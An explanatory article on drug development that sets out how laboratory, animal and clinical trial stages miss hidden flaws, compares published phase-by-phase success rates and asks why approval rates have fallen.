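# Drug development failure rates and how often staged tests miss hidden flaws

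## The stages of drug testing and two ways to measure what they miss

Drug development is the sequence of experiments that a possible medicine goes through before a regulator allows its sale. Companies start with cheap tests on molecules and cells, then move to animals, then to a few dozen people and finally to thousands, dropping candidates at every stage. A candidate is a molecule paired with a disease, so one molecule tried against both asthma and stroke counts as two. Only about one in ten of the programmes that pass the laboratory and animal tests and reach human trials ends in approval, as Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) note in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*.

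We need two terms to discuss how likely a candidate is to still be flawed after passing a test. A check is one stage of testing together with the pass mark that decides which candidates go on. A hidden flaw is a property that a candidate has when it passes a check and that would stop it from being a safe and effective treatment. The flaw can be in the molecule, which may be toxic to the liver, for example, or in the idea behind it, if the molecule acts as its designers intended but the disease continues.

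### The checks in order

Work usually begins with a target, the protein or other part of the body that the drug is meant to act on. *Drug Development*, a guide from the NIH Clinical Center, the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health, lists three practical requirements: a drug molecule must be able to reach the target, binding must produce a biological response, and researchers must be able to measure that response both in the test tube and in a living body. Much of the search for a target consists of reading and mining data from publications, patents and records of gene activity, and may need no new animal or human subjects. A target can meet all three requirements without helping to cause the disease in people. In *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics*, Hingorani, Kuan and colleagues (2019) attribute roughly two in three late-stage failures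 to a wrong choice of target. Human genetics can help somewhat with this choice. Minikel and colleagues estimate that drug mechanisms with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it.

The next stage uses assays, laboratory tests that each measure one property of a candidate, such as how tightly it binds to the target or how much of it is needed to halve the target's activity in a cell culture. Assays involve no people or animals and can test very large numbers of molecules. Scannell and Bosley (2016) point out in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that strict pass marks depend on fast screening, since a laboratory that keeps only the top 1% of its molecules must screen about a hundred for each one it keeps. But a dish has no gut, liver or bloodstream, so a molecule can bind very tightly in an assay and never reach the right tissue in a patient. Assays also can't correct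 a bad choice of target, because the top-scoring molecules will be the ones that act most strongly on the wrong target.

Animal studies test the candidate in a whole body. In efficacy studies, researchers give it to animals in which they have produced something like the human disease. In toxicity studies, they check for harm at rising doses. They also track how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes the drug. International guidelines call for safety data from two species, a rodent and a non-rodent such as a dog or monkey, according to the *Review of the use of two species in regulatory toxicology studies*, a project of the NC3Rs, a British body that works to reduce animal testing. Dosing in animals must last at least about as long as the human trial it supports. For human treatment beyond six months, six months of dosing in rodents and nine in the other species is generally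 enough, according to the patient-education body EUPATI.

These studies are usually not very large, according to *Step 2*, a public guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A typical antibody programme uses 144 monkeys in total, an FDA figure that Nexithon Technologies repeats in *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). Groups of this size can miss uncommon harms. Larger groups would catch more of them, but would not reveal a harm or benefit that depends on human biology, or correct for a laboratory disease that only superficially resembles the human one. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) amended its rules to make clear that developers may use organ chips, human cells or computer models for safety testing before human trials, where appropriate. It did not abolish animal studies or change its standards of evidence.

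In Phase I, researchers give a drug to people for the first time. eCFR's *§ 312.21 Phases of an investigation*, the US regulation that defines the phases, gives the usual size as 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers. Researchers raise the dose and record side effects and how the body processes the drug. They may see early signs of benefit, but a trial this small and short can hardly establish it. The trial can also miss serious harms. If a drug seriously harms one person in 100, there is about a 45% chance (0.99^80) that none of 80 participants will be seriously harmed.

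In Phase II, at most a few hundred patients take the drug, usually in a controlled comparison that lasts from several months to two years. This is normally the first serious test of whether the drug does anything for the disease, but it is still a weak one. FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, describes such trials as too small to show whether a drug will be beneficial. Chance variation can hide a modest benefit or make a useless drug look effective. The trials also end too soon to detect harms that take years to appear.

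Phase III trials enrol from several hundred to several thousand patients and run for one to four years. They supply most of the safety data and are large enough to measure benefit with some precision, but they can still miss a great deal, as regulators have documented. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), an international guideline for drugs taken long-term for diseases that are not life-threatening, gives an expected total of about 1,500 treated people across all the trials, including 300 to 600 treated for six months and only 100 for a full year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, under the guideline this gives reasonable assurance that the true yearly rate is no more than 3%. At a rate of 3%, the chance of seeing no case in 100 people is just under 5%. A drug that seriously harms one patient in 50 each year could therefore cause no serious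 reactions in the 100 people treated for a year.

Under the guideline, trials are not expected to characterise harms rarer than one in 1,000. If the true rate is one in 1,000, there is a 22% chance that no case turns up among 1,500 people treated, and a single case would be weak evidence that the drug caused it.

Regulatory review does not test the drug on any more patients. Officials use the company's evidence to decide whether benefits outweigh risks, so they will usually miss a flaw that did not show up in the trials. For more than half a century the FDA typically required two convincing trials, which the news site Eyewire describes as protection against a trial that succeeds by chance. In February 2026 two senior FDA officials, Prasad and Makary (2026), announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one good trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally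 be enough. That evidence can include animal models or results from similar drugs.

At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has about a one-in-40 chance of looking effective in a single trial, and about a one-in-1,600 chance of looking effective in both of two independent trials. A second trial gives no such protection against a design flaw that both trials share, such as ending too early to detect the harm.

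After approval, drugs are monitored through formal Phase IV studies of several thousand people and reports from ordinary use. The FDA's *Guidance for Industry* on drug safety monitoring notes that a newly marketed drug may reach a much larger population in a short time, in settings unlike those of the trials. This wider use can reveal rare harms that the trials missed. A rare and unusual injury stands out in reports, but because ordinary patients have no matched placebo group, a modest increase in a common illness can go unnoticed for a long time.

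### Four rates and 1,000 candidates

Each of these checks makes mistakes, and there are two different ways to count them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are sound, meaning they would make safe and effective treatments, and a check passes 80% of the sound candidates and 20% of the flawed ones.

| | Passed | Stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Flawed | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

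The base rate is the share of candidates entering the check that are sound, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. The sound pass rate, also called power or the true positive rate, is the share of sound candidates that pass, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The miss rate is the share of flawed candidates that pass, here 190 of 950, or 20%. The flawed share is the share of *passed* candidates that are flawed, here 190 of 230, or 83%.

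People often confuse the miss rate with the flawed share. Both start from the same 190 flawed candidates that passed, but the miss rate divides them by all flawed candidates, while the flawed share divides them by all candidates that passed. The usual names add to the confusion. Drug statisticians call the miss rate the false positive rate, because they count a pass as a positive, and they call the flawed share the false discovery rate. Although this check stopped four in five flawed candidates, five in six of the candidates that passed were flawed.

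Only the flawed share answers the question of how far to trust a candidate that has passed, and it depends on the base rate as much as on the check. If 500 of the 1,000 had been sound, the same check would have passed 400 sound candidates and 100 flawed ones, for a flawed share of 20%. Had only 5 been sound, it would have passed 4 sound and 199 flawed, and the flawed share would be 98%. Hingorani and colleagues put the relation into one formula, which in the terms used here reads:

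flawed share = miss rate × (1 − base rate) / [sound pass rate × base rate + miss rate × (1 − base rate)]

Odds make the same relation easier to handle. The odds of soundness are the number of sound candidates divided by the number of flawed ones. A check multiplies the top of that fraction by the sound pass rate and the bottom by the miss rate, so:

odds after the check = odds before the check × (sound pass rate / miss rate)

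In the example, the odds that a drug is sound start at 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The check passes 80% of sound drugs and 20% of flawed ones, so among drugs that pass, the odds are four times higher, at 4 to 19 (40 to 190). To make the odds even, the check would have to multiply them by 19. If it still passed 80% of sound drugs, it could miss only about 4% of flawed ones.

Strictness alone therefore doesn't make a test useful. A test that passes 1% of flawed candidates and 1% of sound ones has a very low miss rate, but it only reduces the number of candidates. The odds that a remaining candidate is sound are the same as before the test.

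Scannell and Bosley apply the rule in turn to discovery, preclinical work and clinical trials, with one ratio for each stage. A second check with the same two rates would pass 32 of the 40 sound candidates and 38 of the 190 flawed ones, reducing the flawed share from 83% to 54%. This calculation assumes that the second check's rates hold for the candidates that reach it. The 190 flawed candidates have already passed one test, and they may well pass the next if it resembles the first.

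### What later failures show

Suppose all 230 candidates that passed enter a large, reliable trial, and 190 fail. The flawed share of those that passed is then 190 of 230, and we can calculate it without knowing anything about the 770 that did not pass.

Real trials are less reliable than that, and most checks are not even compared with a trial. Scannell and Bosley point out that companies test nearly every decision only against the next step in the process, which is itself imperfect. If the trial passed 80% of the sound candidates and 5% of the flawed ones, 32 sound candidates and 9 or 10 flawed ones would pass, and about 82% of the entrants would fail. That is very close to the true flawed share of 83%, but partly by luck, because the number of sound candidates that failed is roughly equal to the number of flawed ones that passed. Nearly a quarter of the candidates that passed would still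 be flawed.

The miss rate is harder to measure, because the check stopped most of the flawed candidates it counts, and companies seldom go back to find out how those would have performed. It also can't be worked out from the failure rate in later trials alone. Suppose three laboratories each start with 1,000 candidates. The first is the laboratory in the example, with 50 sound candidates and a miss rate of 20%. The second has only 5 sound candidates but a much better check, which passes 4 of them and 19 of the 995 flawed ones, a miss rate of 1.9%. The third has 174 sound candidates and no check, so it sends everything on and its miss rate is 100%. In all three laboratories, 83% of the candidates that reach the trial will fail there.

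It helps a good deal to know how many candidates the check stopped. Then:

miss rate = share of candidates passed × flawed share / (1 − base rate)

For the example, this gives 0.23 × 0.83 / 0.95, or 20%. The base rate is still a guess, but a wrong guess changes the miss rate little here. If the check passed every sound candidate, the base rate must have been 4% and the miss rate 19.8%. If it did no better than chance, the base rate was 17.4% and the miss rate 23%. These figures don't show whether the check was useful, since it could have passed anywhere from 23% to 100% of sound candidates.

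Hingorani and colleagues faced this problem when they estimated the quality of preclinical research from published success rates. They had figures for the share of programmes that succeed at the preclinical stage and the share that succeed in the clinic, but they had to assume a sound pass rate of 80% at both stages and a clinical miss rate of 5%. They also treated a wrong target as the only reason for clinical failure, although they attribute about two-thirds of failures to it.

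A more direct way to measure what a test misses is to run it on drugs with known faults. The company Emulate did this with 27 drugs and a liver chip, a small device that holds living liver cells. Nexithon Technologies gives the chip's sensitivity, the share of harmful drugs it catches, as 87%, so the miss rate was 13%. The chip raised no false alarms on the harmless drugs in the set. But 27 drugs is a small sample, and the harmful ones were necessarily drugs already known to cause harm. A new candidate may cause harm in some other way, and the 13% figure doesn't show how often the chip would miss that.

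## The industry's count of failures, phase by phase

Human trials supply a far larger sample than 27 drugs on a chip. Citeline is one of several companies that keep databases recording when each drug programme moves to the next phase and when its owner abandons it. It sells this information to drug companies and investors. In *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, Chancellor (2024) used Citeline's Biomedtracker database to analyse 10,954 programmes from 2014 to 2023. A programme here is one drug aimed at one disease, which is also what "candidate" means above.

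The basic measure is the phase-transition success rate: of the programmes that leave a phase, whether by advancing or by stopping, the share that advance. Chancellor's rates are 47.3% for Phase I, 28.0% for Phase II, 55.0% for Phase III and 91.8% for regulatory review. Their product is the likelihood of approval, the estimated chance that a programme entering Phase I eventually reaches the market:

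0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.067, or 6.7%

For 1,000 programmes entering Phase I, the rates work out like this:

| Stage | Enter | Advance | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 1,000 | 473 | 527 |
| Phase II | 473 | 132 | 341 |
| Phase III | 132 | 73 | 59 |
| Review | 73 | 67 | 6 |

Phase II has the lowest success rate, but more programmes end in Phase I because more enter it. The success rate at review slightly understates how often the FDA rejects applications. *Clinical Development Success Rates 2006-2015* (2016), an earlier report by the biotechnology trade association BIO from the same database, counts a drug as approved even if the FDA turned it down several times first. Only 37% of applications for psychiatric drugs succeeded at the first review, though about nine in ten eventually did.

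The 1,000 programmes are hypothetical. Each rate comes from whichever programmes left that phase during the ten years, much as demographers calculate life expectancy from one year's death rates at every age. In BIO's report, about 2,264 of the 3,582 programmes that left Phase I between 2006 and 2015 advanced, yet 3,862 programmes left Phase II in the same period. Many of those must have entered Phase II before 2006 or started there, as a drug often can if it has already passed safety tests for another disease. Multiplying the rates gives a good forecast for a new programme only if they hold steady for the decade or so that development takes, and they have not been steady.

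### The same trials counted in other ways

Chancellor's figure is the fourth in a series from this database. The first, which Hay and colleagues published in 2014, is the source of the common claim that one drug in ten succeeds. In *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) quote the phase rates from the 2014 paper and from BIO's next report, which covers 2011 to 2020.

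| Source | Years | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | Review | Likelihood of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hay and colleagues | 2003–2011 | 64% | 32% | 60% | 83% | 10.4% |
| BIO | 2006–2015 | 63.2% | 30.7% | 58.1% | 85.3% | 9.6% |
| BIO's next report | 2011–2020 | 52.0% | 28.9% | 57.8% | 90.6% | 7.9% |
| Chancellor | 2014–2023 | 47.3% | 28.0% | 55.0% | 91.8% | 6.7% |

Other counts are higher, some about twice as high. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, put the likelihood of approval at 13.8%, using trial records from 2000 to 2015 on more than 21,000 compounds. Schuhmacher and colleagues found an average of 14.3% at 18 leading companies between 2006 and 2022. The IQVIA Institute, the research arm of another data company, reported a composite success rate of 10.8% for 2023. According to Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s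 Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, the institute's latest annual review showed industry-wide rates unchanged from a year earlier, although a small group of AI-enabled programmes did better in Phase I.

Part of the spread comes from the unit of counting. If a company tests a drug against five diseases and wins approval for one, the result can be counted as one success among five programmes or one success for one drug. When Wong and colleagues counted only each drug's lead indication, the main disease its developer was pursuing, the likelihood of approval rose from 13.8% to 21.6%. The same change raised it from 10.4% to 15.3% in Hay and colleagues' data. Counting by programme is better for studying hidden flaws because a drug can work against one disease and fail against another, but it counts some flaws several times. If a drug tested in five programmes damages the liver,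 all five may end and be counted as separate failures.

Gaps in the records matter just as much. Wong and colleagues applied the usual phase-by-phase method, which uses only the transitions that appear in the data, to their own data and got 6.9%, half of their main estimate. For the main estimate, they reconstructed each programme's path. If a drug had Phase I and Phase III trials on record but no Phase II trial, they assumed it had passed Phase II. If a programme showed no further activity for a set time after its last trial (360 days after Phase I, 540 after Phase II, 900 after Phase III), they counted it as stopped.

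The two methods can give different rates from the same data. Suppose 100 programmes enter Phase I and 50 advance, so the true rate is 50%. If the database lacks the Phase I trials of 20 of the 50 that advanced, phase-by-phase counting gives 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. The path method infers the 20 missing passes from later records and gives the correct 50%. Now suppose the database also lacks the trials of 20 of the 50 that stopped. The path method can't infer these because they have no later records, so it gives 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. Phase-by-phase counting gives 30 out of 60, which happens to be correct.

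Which method is more accurate therefore depends on whether the missing trials are mostly successes or mostly failures. There is reason to suspect failures in Phase I, because BIO's report notes that some larger companies may not consider a failed Phase I programme important enough to announce. If a quarter of all Phase I stops never reached BIO's data, the true Phase I rate for 2006 to 2015 was 56%, not 63%, and the likelihood of approval was 8.6%. The path method cannot correct for these missing failures, so 13.8% is probably too high.

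Schuhmacher and colleagues divided each company's number of new drugs approved by its number of drugs in trials, instead of using phase rates. The results ranged from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen. The 14.3% is the average of the 18 company rates; pooling the companies gives 13.1%, or 274 approvals from 2,092 drugs. Each drug counts once, however many diseases it treats. AbbVie's Humira has eight adult and four paediatric or juvenile uses and earned almost $200 billion, but this method counts it as at most one success.

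Dividing approvals by the number of drugs entering trials can misstate the success rate. A drug that entered trials in 2021 counts as unapproved although it has not had time to finish them, while some approvals from the early years belong to drugs that entered trials before 2006. Large companies also buy many of their drugs. Schuhmacher and colleagues note that 65% of the leading companies' newly approved drugs in 2015 to 2021 came from outside, mostly from biotechnology firms. A drug bought after Phase II has already passed the stages where most programmes fail, and the failures count against the smaller firms.

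The mix of diseases also affects the average. In Chancellor's data, the likelihood of approval ranges from 19.1% for blood disorders to 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory disease. Leaving out cancer raises BIO's figure from 9.6% to 11.9% and Wong and colleagues' figure from 13.8% to 20.9%. How a category is defined can matter even more than the mix. For rare diseases, BIO reported a likelihood of approval of 25.3% and Wong and colleagues 6.2%. BIO had left rare cancers out of the category, and when Wong and colleagues did the same, their figure rose to 13.6%.

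The phase-by-phase figure of about 7% is the better guide for a typical company starting a programme now, because it is recent, counts candidates and includes small firms. A large company that counts drugs rather than programmes could reasonably expect twice that.

### Why companies stop programmes

A company may drop a sound drug because it has run out of money or a rival got there first, so not every failure means the drug was flawed. The review *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes* reports a breakdown by Harrison of 218 failures between Phase II and submission to regulators in 2013 to 2015. Of the 174 for which companies gave a reason, 52% failed for lack of efficacy, 24% for safety, 15% for strategic reasons and 6% for commercial reasons. In a similar count of 105 late-stage failures with stated reasons in 2011 and 2012, 56% were for efficacy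 and 28% for safety.

Older data look much the same. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) collected 36 datasets on reasons for failure from 17 publications, covering 1963 to 2016. On average, 77% of failures had a biological reason, meaning efficacy, safety or the way the body handles the drug. Several team members work for groups that oppose animal testing or for companies that sell alternatives, and the paper argues for those alternatives. But its average is almost identical to Harrison's 76% for efficacy and safety together, and it counts undisclosed reasons as non-biological, which if anything lowers the biological share.

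Newer figures seem to contradict this. Epistemic AI (2026), which sells AI tools to drug developers, announced an analysis by Bowling and colleagues of 3,180 trials terminated between 2013 and 2023. In that analysis, the rate of late-stage terminations rose from 11% to 22%, and business and strategic reasons overtook lack of efficacy as the leading cause. AdisInsight's *Discontinued and Suspended clinical trials in 2024*, which covers January to July, lists 226 trials stopped for strategic reasons and only 65 for failure to show efficacy or safety. Another 30 were stopped after interim analyses, some of which had found harm or no prospect of benefit.

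The explanation is probably that terminated trials are an unrepresentative sample of failures. A trial that runs to its planned end and shows that the drug does not work counts as completed, so it never appears among the terminations. Wong and colleagues found that 81% of Phase II trials and 85% of Phase III trials reach completion, far more than the share of programmes that advance. So a large part of the efficacy failures must come from completed trials, whereas a business decision can cut a trial short at any time. Bowling's figures are decent evidence that business stops have become more common, but they don't show what share of failed *programmes* ended for business reasons. Harrison's smaller and older dataset is a better guide to that.

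These breakdowns all rely on what companies choose to disclose. A fifth of the failures Harrison counted had no stated reason, and Clinical Trials Arena found no specific reason for 24% of the trials terminated between 2010 and 2021. Stated reasons can also hide a drug's flaw or overstate it. A company with disappointing results may announce a change of strategy, or it may report insufficient efficacy for a drug that helps patients, but less than a competitor's product does.

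Even a real efficacy failure can have more than one cause. In a letter criticising Filipova and colleagues, Groenen attributed such failures largely to human decisions, including poor validation of the target. Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Six decades of evidence*, replied that choices about disease, dose, patients and endpoints may well contribute, and that their 77% describes reported reasons, not ultimate causes. A count of hidden flaws should include drugs aimed at the wrong target, but not good drugs that failed because the trial dose was too low.

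### Phase II without the commercial stops

We can use Harrison's breakdown to estimate how much of Phase II attrition is evidence of a flaw. Of every 100 programmes that leave Phase II, 28 advance and 72 stop. If 76% of the stops are for efficacy or safety, about 55 programmes stop for those reasons and 17 for business or operational reasons. If we exclude those 17, the success rate rises from 28% to 34% (28 of 83).

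Harrison's figures cover everything from Phase II to submission, so applying them to Phase II alone is an approximation. They are also a decade old, and stops for business reasons may have become more common since. The table shows how the result changes with the share of stops unrelated to efficacy or safety.

| Share of stops for other reasons | Efficacy and safety stops per 100 programmes | Success rate without the other stops |
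|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 28% |
| 24% (Harrison) | 55 | 34% |
| 50% | 36 | 44% |

Even if half of all stops were for commercial reasons, well above the share Harrison reports, more than half of the remaining programmes would still fail on efficacy or safety.

Leaving programmes out of the count assumes they would have done about as well as the rest. They might have done worse, since a company short of money usually keeps its most promising drugs and drops the doubtful ones. With Harrison's shares, the pass rate could be anywhere from 28%, if all 17 dropped programmes would have failed, to 45%, if all would have passed. The true figure is probably in the lower half of that range.

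The same correction raises the Phase III success rate from 55% to 62%. Together the two changes raise the chance of approval for a programme entering Phase II from 14% to 19%. Commercial stops therefore distort the success rates, but by a fairly small amount. About four in five programmes that enter Phase II still fail, even after excluding those that their owners abandon for other reasons.

### Why the rates have fallen

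The likelihood of approval in the Biomedtracker series fell from 10.4% to 6.7% in about a decade. Over a longer period, the decline looks less steady. Filipova and colleagues averaged published failure rates by decade and got 90% for the 1960s, about 80% for the 1970s and 1980s, 88% for the 1990s and 91% since 2000. The early figures are rough because they come mostly from company surveys that seldom covered more than 300 drugs.

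The databases also disagree about recent years. Wong and colleagues found that the overall rate fell from 11.2% in 2005 to 5.2% in 2013 and then rose, although they warn that their last year, 2015, looks better than it was because some failures had not yet shown up. The IQVIA Institute's composite rate rose in 2023, and its *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) reports better Phase III results in 2024, but Chancellor's data show a further fall in 2021 to 2023. IQVIA also counts each pairing of drug and disease as a programme, so the unit of counting does not explain the disagreement. A decline up to about 2013 is well supported, but the trend since then is less certain.

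Most of the decline in the Biomedtracker series occurred in Phase I. Chancellor gives a Phase I success rate of over 75% for 2006 to 2008 and under 40% for 2021 to 2023. The fall in Phase I success between BIO's report for 2006 to 2015 and Chancellor's for 2014 to 2023 would alone have cut the likelihood of approval from 9.6% to 7.2%. Success rates fell slightly in Phases II and III and rose slightly at regulatory review.

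Chancellor's main explanation for the lower Phase I success rate is that companies now stop weak drugs sooner. Phase I used to be a safety test in healthy volunteers, but companies increasingly enrol patients and look for early signs that the drug is working, to avoid paying for larger trials. On its own, this change should have raised the Phase II success rate, but that rate fell from 31% to 28%. Under BIO's rates, 632 of every 1,000 programmes reached Phase II and 194 passed it. Under Chancellor's, only 473 reach Phase II. If the stricter Phase I had removed only programmes that were going to fail anyway, the same 194 would still pass, and the Phase II success rate would be 41%.

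So either Phase I has become stricter without becoming noticeably better at telling sound candidates from flawed ones, or something other than better screening is removing programmes. *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, a summary from Citeline's parent company, Norstella, acknowledges that early signs of efficacy don't fully explain the drop in success rates, since Phase I is still largely a safety test.

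Another explanation is that companies have shifted toward harder diseases, above all cancer. Cancer accounted for 31% of the transitions in BIO's report, and according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026) it made up 38% of industry trial starts in 2025. These are different measures, but they give a rough idea of the shift. At BIO's success rates of 5.1% for cancer and 11.9% for everything else, raising cancer's share from 31% to 38% would lower the overall rate by only about half a percentage point.

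The rates also fell within individual diseases. BIO and Chancellor both give figures for 13 disease areas, and the later figure is lower in 12 of them. Infectious disease went from 19.1% to 8.4% and respiratory disease from 12.8% to 4.5%. Only psychiatry improved, from 6.2% to 8.8%. Some of these samples are small, but a change in the mix of diseases can't cause rates to fall in nearly every disease area, while harder problems within each area could. Chancellor suggests that companies have already developed the easier drugs, which have raised the standard a new one must meet.

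Crowding fits the pattern better. Chancellor describes many cancer programmes that closely follow a competitor's drug, and says only the most distinctive have any commercial prospects. A programme dropped because the market is full may be sound or flawed. Such terminations lower the Phase I success rate but leave the quality of the remaining programmes about the same, so the Phase II rate should barely change, which is roughly what happened. Bowling and colleagues also found an increase in business-related terminations, which is consistent with this explanation.

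Better record-keeping would also produce this pattern. If Citeline's analysts now learn of Phase I failures that companies once kept quiet, the recorded Phase I success rate falls and the later rates don't change. The published rates don't show whether this or crowding explains the pattern. Either way, the drop from 10.4% to 6.7% is weak evidence that laboratory and animal tests have got worse. The Phase II success rate, which has stayed near 30% in all four editions, is more informative.

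### What a Phase II failure counts against

A drug company might fairly object that a Phase II failure shows the system working as intended, since the trial is meant to find out whether the drug works. Chancellor goes further and argues that companies should celebrate an effective early stop much as they celebrate an approval. Stopping early makes financial sense, because Epistemic AI estimates that a Phase III trial costs $50 million to $250 million per drug.

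The objection is right about Phase II. But a candidate that fails there has already passed every earlier check, so its failure is also evidence about those checks. Based on Harrison's shares, about 37 of every 100 programmes that leave Phase II stop for lack of efficacy and about 17 for safety. The 37 efficacy failures count against the choice of target and the animal studies of efficacy, which were the grounds for expecting the drug to work in patients. They hardly count against Phase I, which is too small and short to establish benefit. The 17 safety failures count against the animal toxicity studies and Phase I, although some of the harms were probably too uncommon for either to detect.

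Phase III results provide the same kind of check on Phase II. About 38% of the programmes that pass Phase II, excluding those stopped for business reasons, fail in Phase III. This is a rough estimate of the share of passed candidates that are flawed, because Phase III results are sometimes wrong too.

The corresponding figure for the checks before Phase I is much worse. As the example of the three laboratories showed, the cause could be poor checks or a low base rate, which here would mean that companies start with very risky ideas. Chancellor points out that an industry seeking only a high success rate would develop nothing but close copies of existing drugs, and that success rates are especially low in diseases such as Alzheimer's, where patients most need new treatments. The clinical databases can't separate poor checks from risky ideas, because they leave out every candidate that laboratory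 and animal tests stopped before Phase I.

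## Estimating the miss rate of preclinical research

To distinguish the effects of poor checks from those of risky ideas, we need to know something about the candidates that never reached people. Hingorani and colleagues tried two ways around the lack of data. First they estimated the base rate from human genetics and calculated what share of the candidates that pass preclinical research (everything before the first human trial) would be flawed. Then they used published success rates to estimate both the base rate and the miss rate. In both calculations, a candidate is a pairing of a target with a disease, and it counts as sound if the target helps to cause the disease.

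### Forward from the number of genes

People have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins. Hingorani and colleagues assume that 100 of them help to cause a typical common disease, so a target picked at random has a 0.5% chance of being causal. They also assume that preclinical experiments meet the usual statistical standards, passing 80% of causal targets and 5% of the others. If researchers tested every gene against one disease, the results would be:

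causal targets that pass: 100 × 0.80 = 80

non-causal targets that pass: 19,900 × 0.05 = 995

flawed share: 995 / (80 + 995) = 92.6%

About 90% of drugs fail in trials. Hingorani and colleagues estimate that a similar share of laboratory discoveries are false, and they treat the resemblance as a sign that these false discoveries cause much of the failure. But their estimate depends heavily on the number of causal genes per disease, which is a rough guess. The estimate is 99.2% with 10 causal genes and 54% with 1,000. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* makes the same calculation for hypothetical drug candidates, 10% of which work, and gets 36%.

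Researchers also don't pick targets at random. Hingorani and colleagues estimate that drugs could act on the products of about 4,000 genes, which makes 40 million possible pairings with the 10,000 diseases in their model. A survey they cite found that drug programmes had tried only 15,101 pairings in two decades. Researchers presumably had a reason for most of those choices, so the true base rate should be above 0.5%.

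The 5% miss rate, the chance that a drug with no effect on the animals looks effective in a single well-run experiment, is harder to defend. A drug can cure a mouse and still do nothing for a patient, and a stricter statistical threshold would not catch it. At a 5% miss rate, only 1,075 of the 20,000 candidates (5.4%) would also pass, whereas the published preclinical success rate that Hingorani and colleagues use is 40%. So the match with the clinical failure rate only weakly supports the model. As with the three laboratories, very different base rates and miss rates can produce the same flawed share.

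### Backward from the success rates

The second calculation starts from what happens to real programmes. Hingorani and colleagues take success rates of 40% for preclinical research and 10% for clinical trials. They assume that the trials pass 80% of candidates with a causal target and 5% of the rest. If *s* is the share of candidates entering trials that have a causal target, then:

0.10 = 0.80*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*)

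*s* = 0.05 / 0.75 = 0.067, or 6.7%

Suppose 1,000 candidates start preclinical research and 400 go on to trials, about 27 with a causal target and 373 without. If preclinical research passes 80% of candidates with a causal target, then about 33 of the original 1,000 had one and 967 did not. Preclinical research therefore passed 373 of the 967 flawed candidates, a miss rate of 38.6%.

| | Start preclinical research | Enter trials | Pass trials |
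|---|---|---|---|
| Causal target | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| Non-causal target | 967 | 373 | 19 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 40 |

This is nearly eight times the 5% in the forward calculation. Careless experiments probably explain part of the gap. Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, reviewed 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries, such as burns and spinal cord damage, in rats, mice and other small animals. Only 18% clearly used a sound method to assign animals at random, and only 34% clearly kept the people who measured the results from knowing which animals were treated. Differences between the animal's disease and the patient's probably explain much of the rest.

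On these figures, passing preclinical research roughly doubles the odds that a target is causal, from 1:29 to 1:14. Developers' choice of targets before any testing helped more, raising the share of causal ones more than sixfold, from 0.5% for a random pick to 3.3%. Despite their own numbers, Hingorani and colleagues conclude that developers do only marginally better than a random pick, and they argue for choosing targets by genetics instead. BenevolentAI, a company that uses AI to find drug targets, paid the salaries of two authors for part of the work, though they report that the company had no role in the analysis.

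### Good drugs that nobody sees again

The 80% sound pass rate for preclinical research is an assumption, so Hingorani and colleagues varied it from 20% to 80%. The last column below shows the odds that a target is causal under each assumed value.

| Assumed sound pass rate | Implied base rate | Implied miss rate | Odds after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.3% | 43% | Halved |
| 40% | 6.7% | 40% | Unchanged |
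| 60% | 4.4% | 39% | 1.5 times as high |
| 80% | 3.3% | 39% | 2.1 times as high |

The miss rate stays close to 40% whatever share of sound candidates preclinical research passes, because nearly all candidates are flawed and 40% of all candidates pass. The value of the testing, however, depends heavily on that share. If preclinical research passes 40% of sound candidates, it does no better than choosing 40% of candidates at random. If it passes 20%, companies would do better to skip it, at least as a test of the target.

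Finding the true miss rate would require giving patients the drugs that failed in animals, which would usually be unethical and a poor use of money. The same problem arises in clinical trials. *The Burden of the "False‐Negatives" in Clinical Development* (Burt, Button and colleagues, 2017) points out that developers usually drop an effective drug if it fails a trial, so there is little evidence on how many such drugs exist.

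In a simulation, 100 treatments enter Phase II, 25 of them effective, and the Phase II trial detects an effective treatment only half the time. Each treatment that passes must then succeed in two Phase III trials, each with a 90% chance of detecting a real benefit. About 10 of the 25 effective treatments pass all three trials, so testing discards the other 60%. Yet about 99% of the treatments that pass all three are effective, so a company that looked only at its approved drugs would see an almost perfect record.

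The most profitable policy in the simulation was a more lenient Phase II, which passed 20% of ineffective treatments instead of 5%, but also 95% of effective ones. Under this policy, 19 of the 25 effective treatments passed both phases, and profit rose by 77%. That result assumes each success earns $2.5 billion, and much of the advantage disappears if only 10% of the treatments are effective. The simulation's starting assumptions also fit the historical data poorly. In the version meant to represent current practice, 16% of treatments pass Phase II, compared with 28% in Chancellor's data. The 60% loss therefore illustrates how large the problem could be, but the real loss may be quite different.

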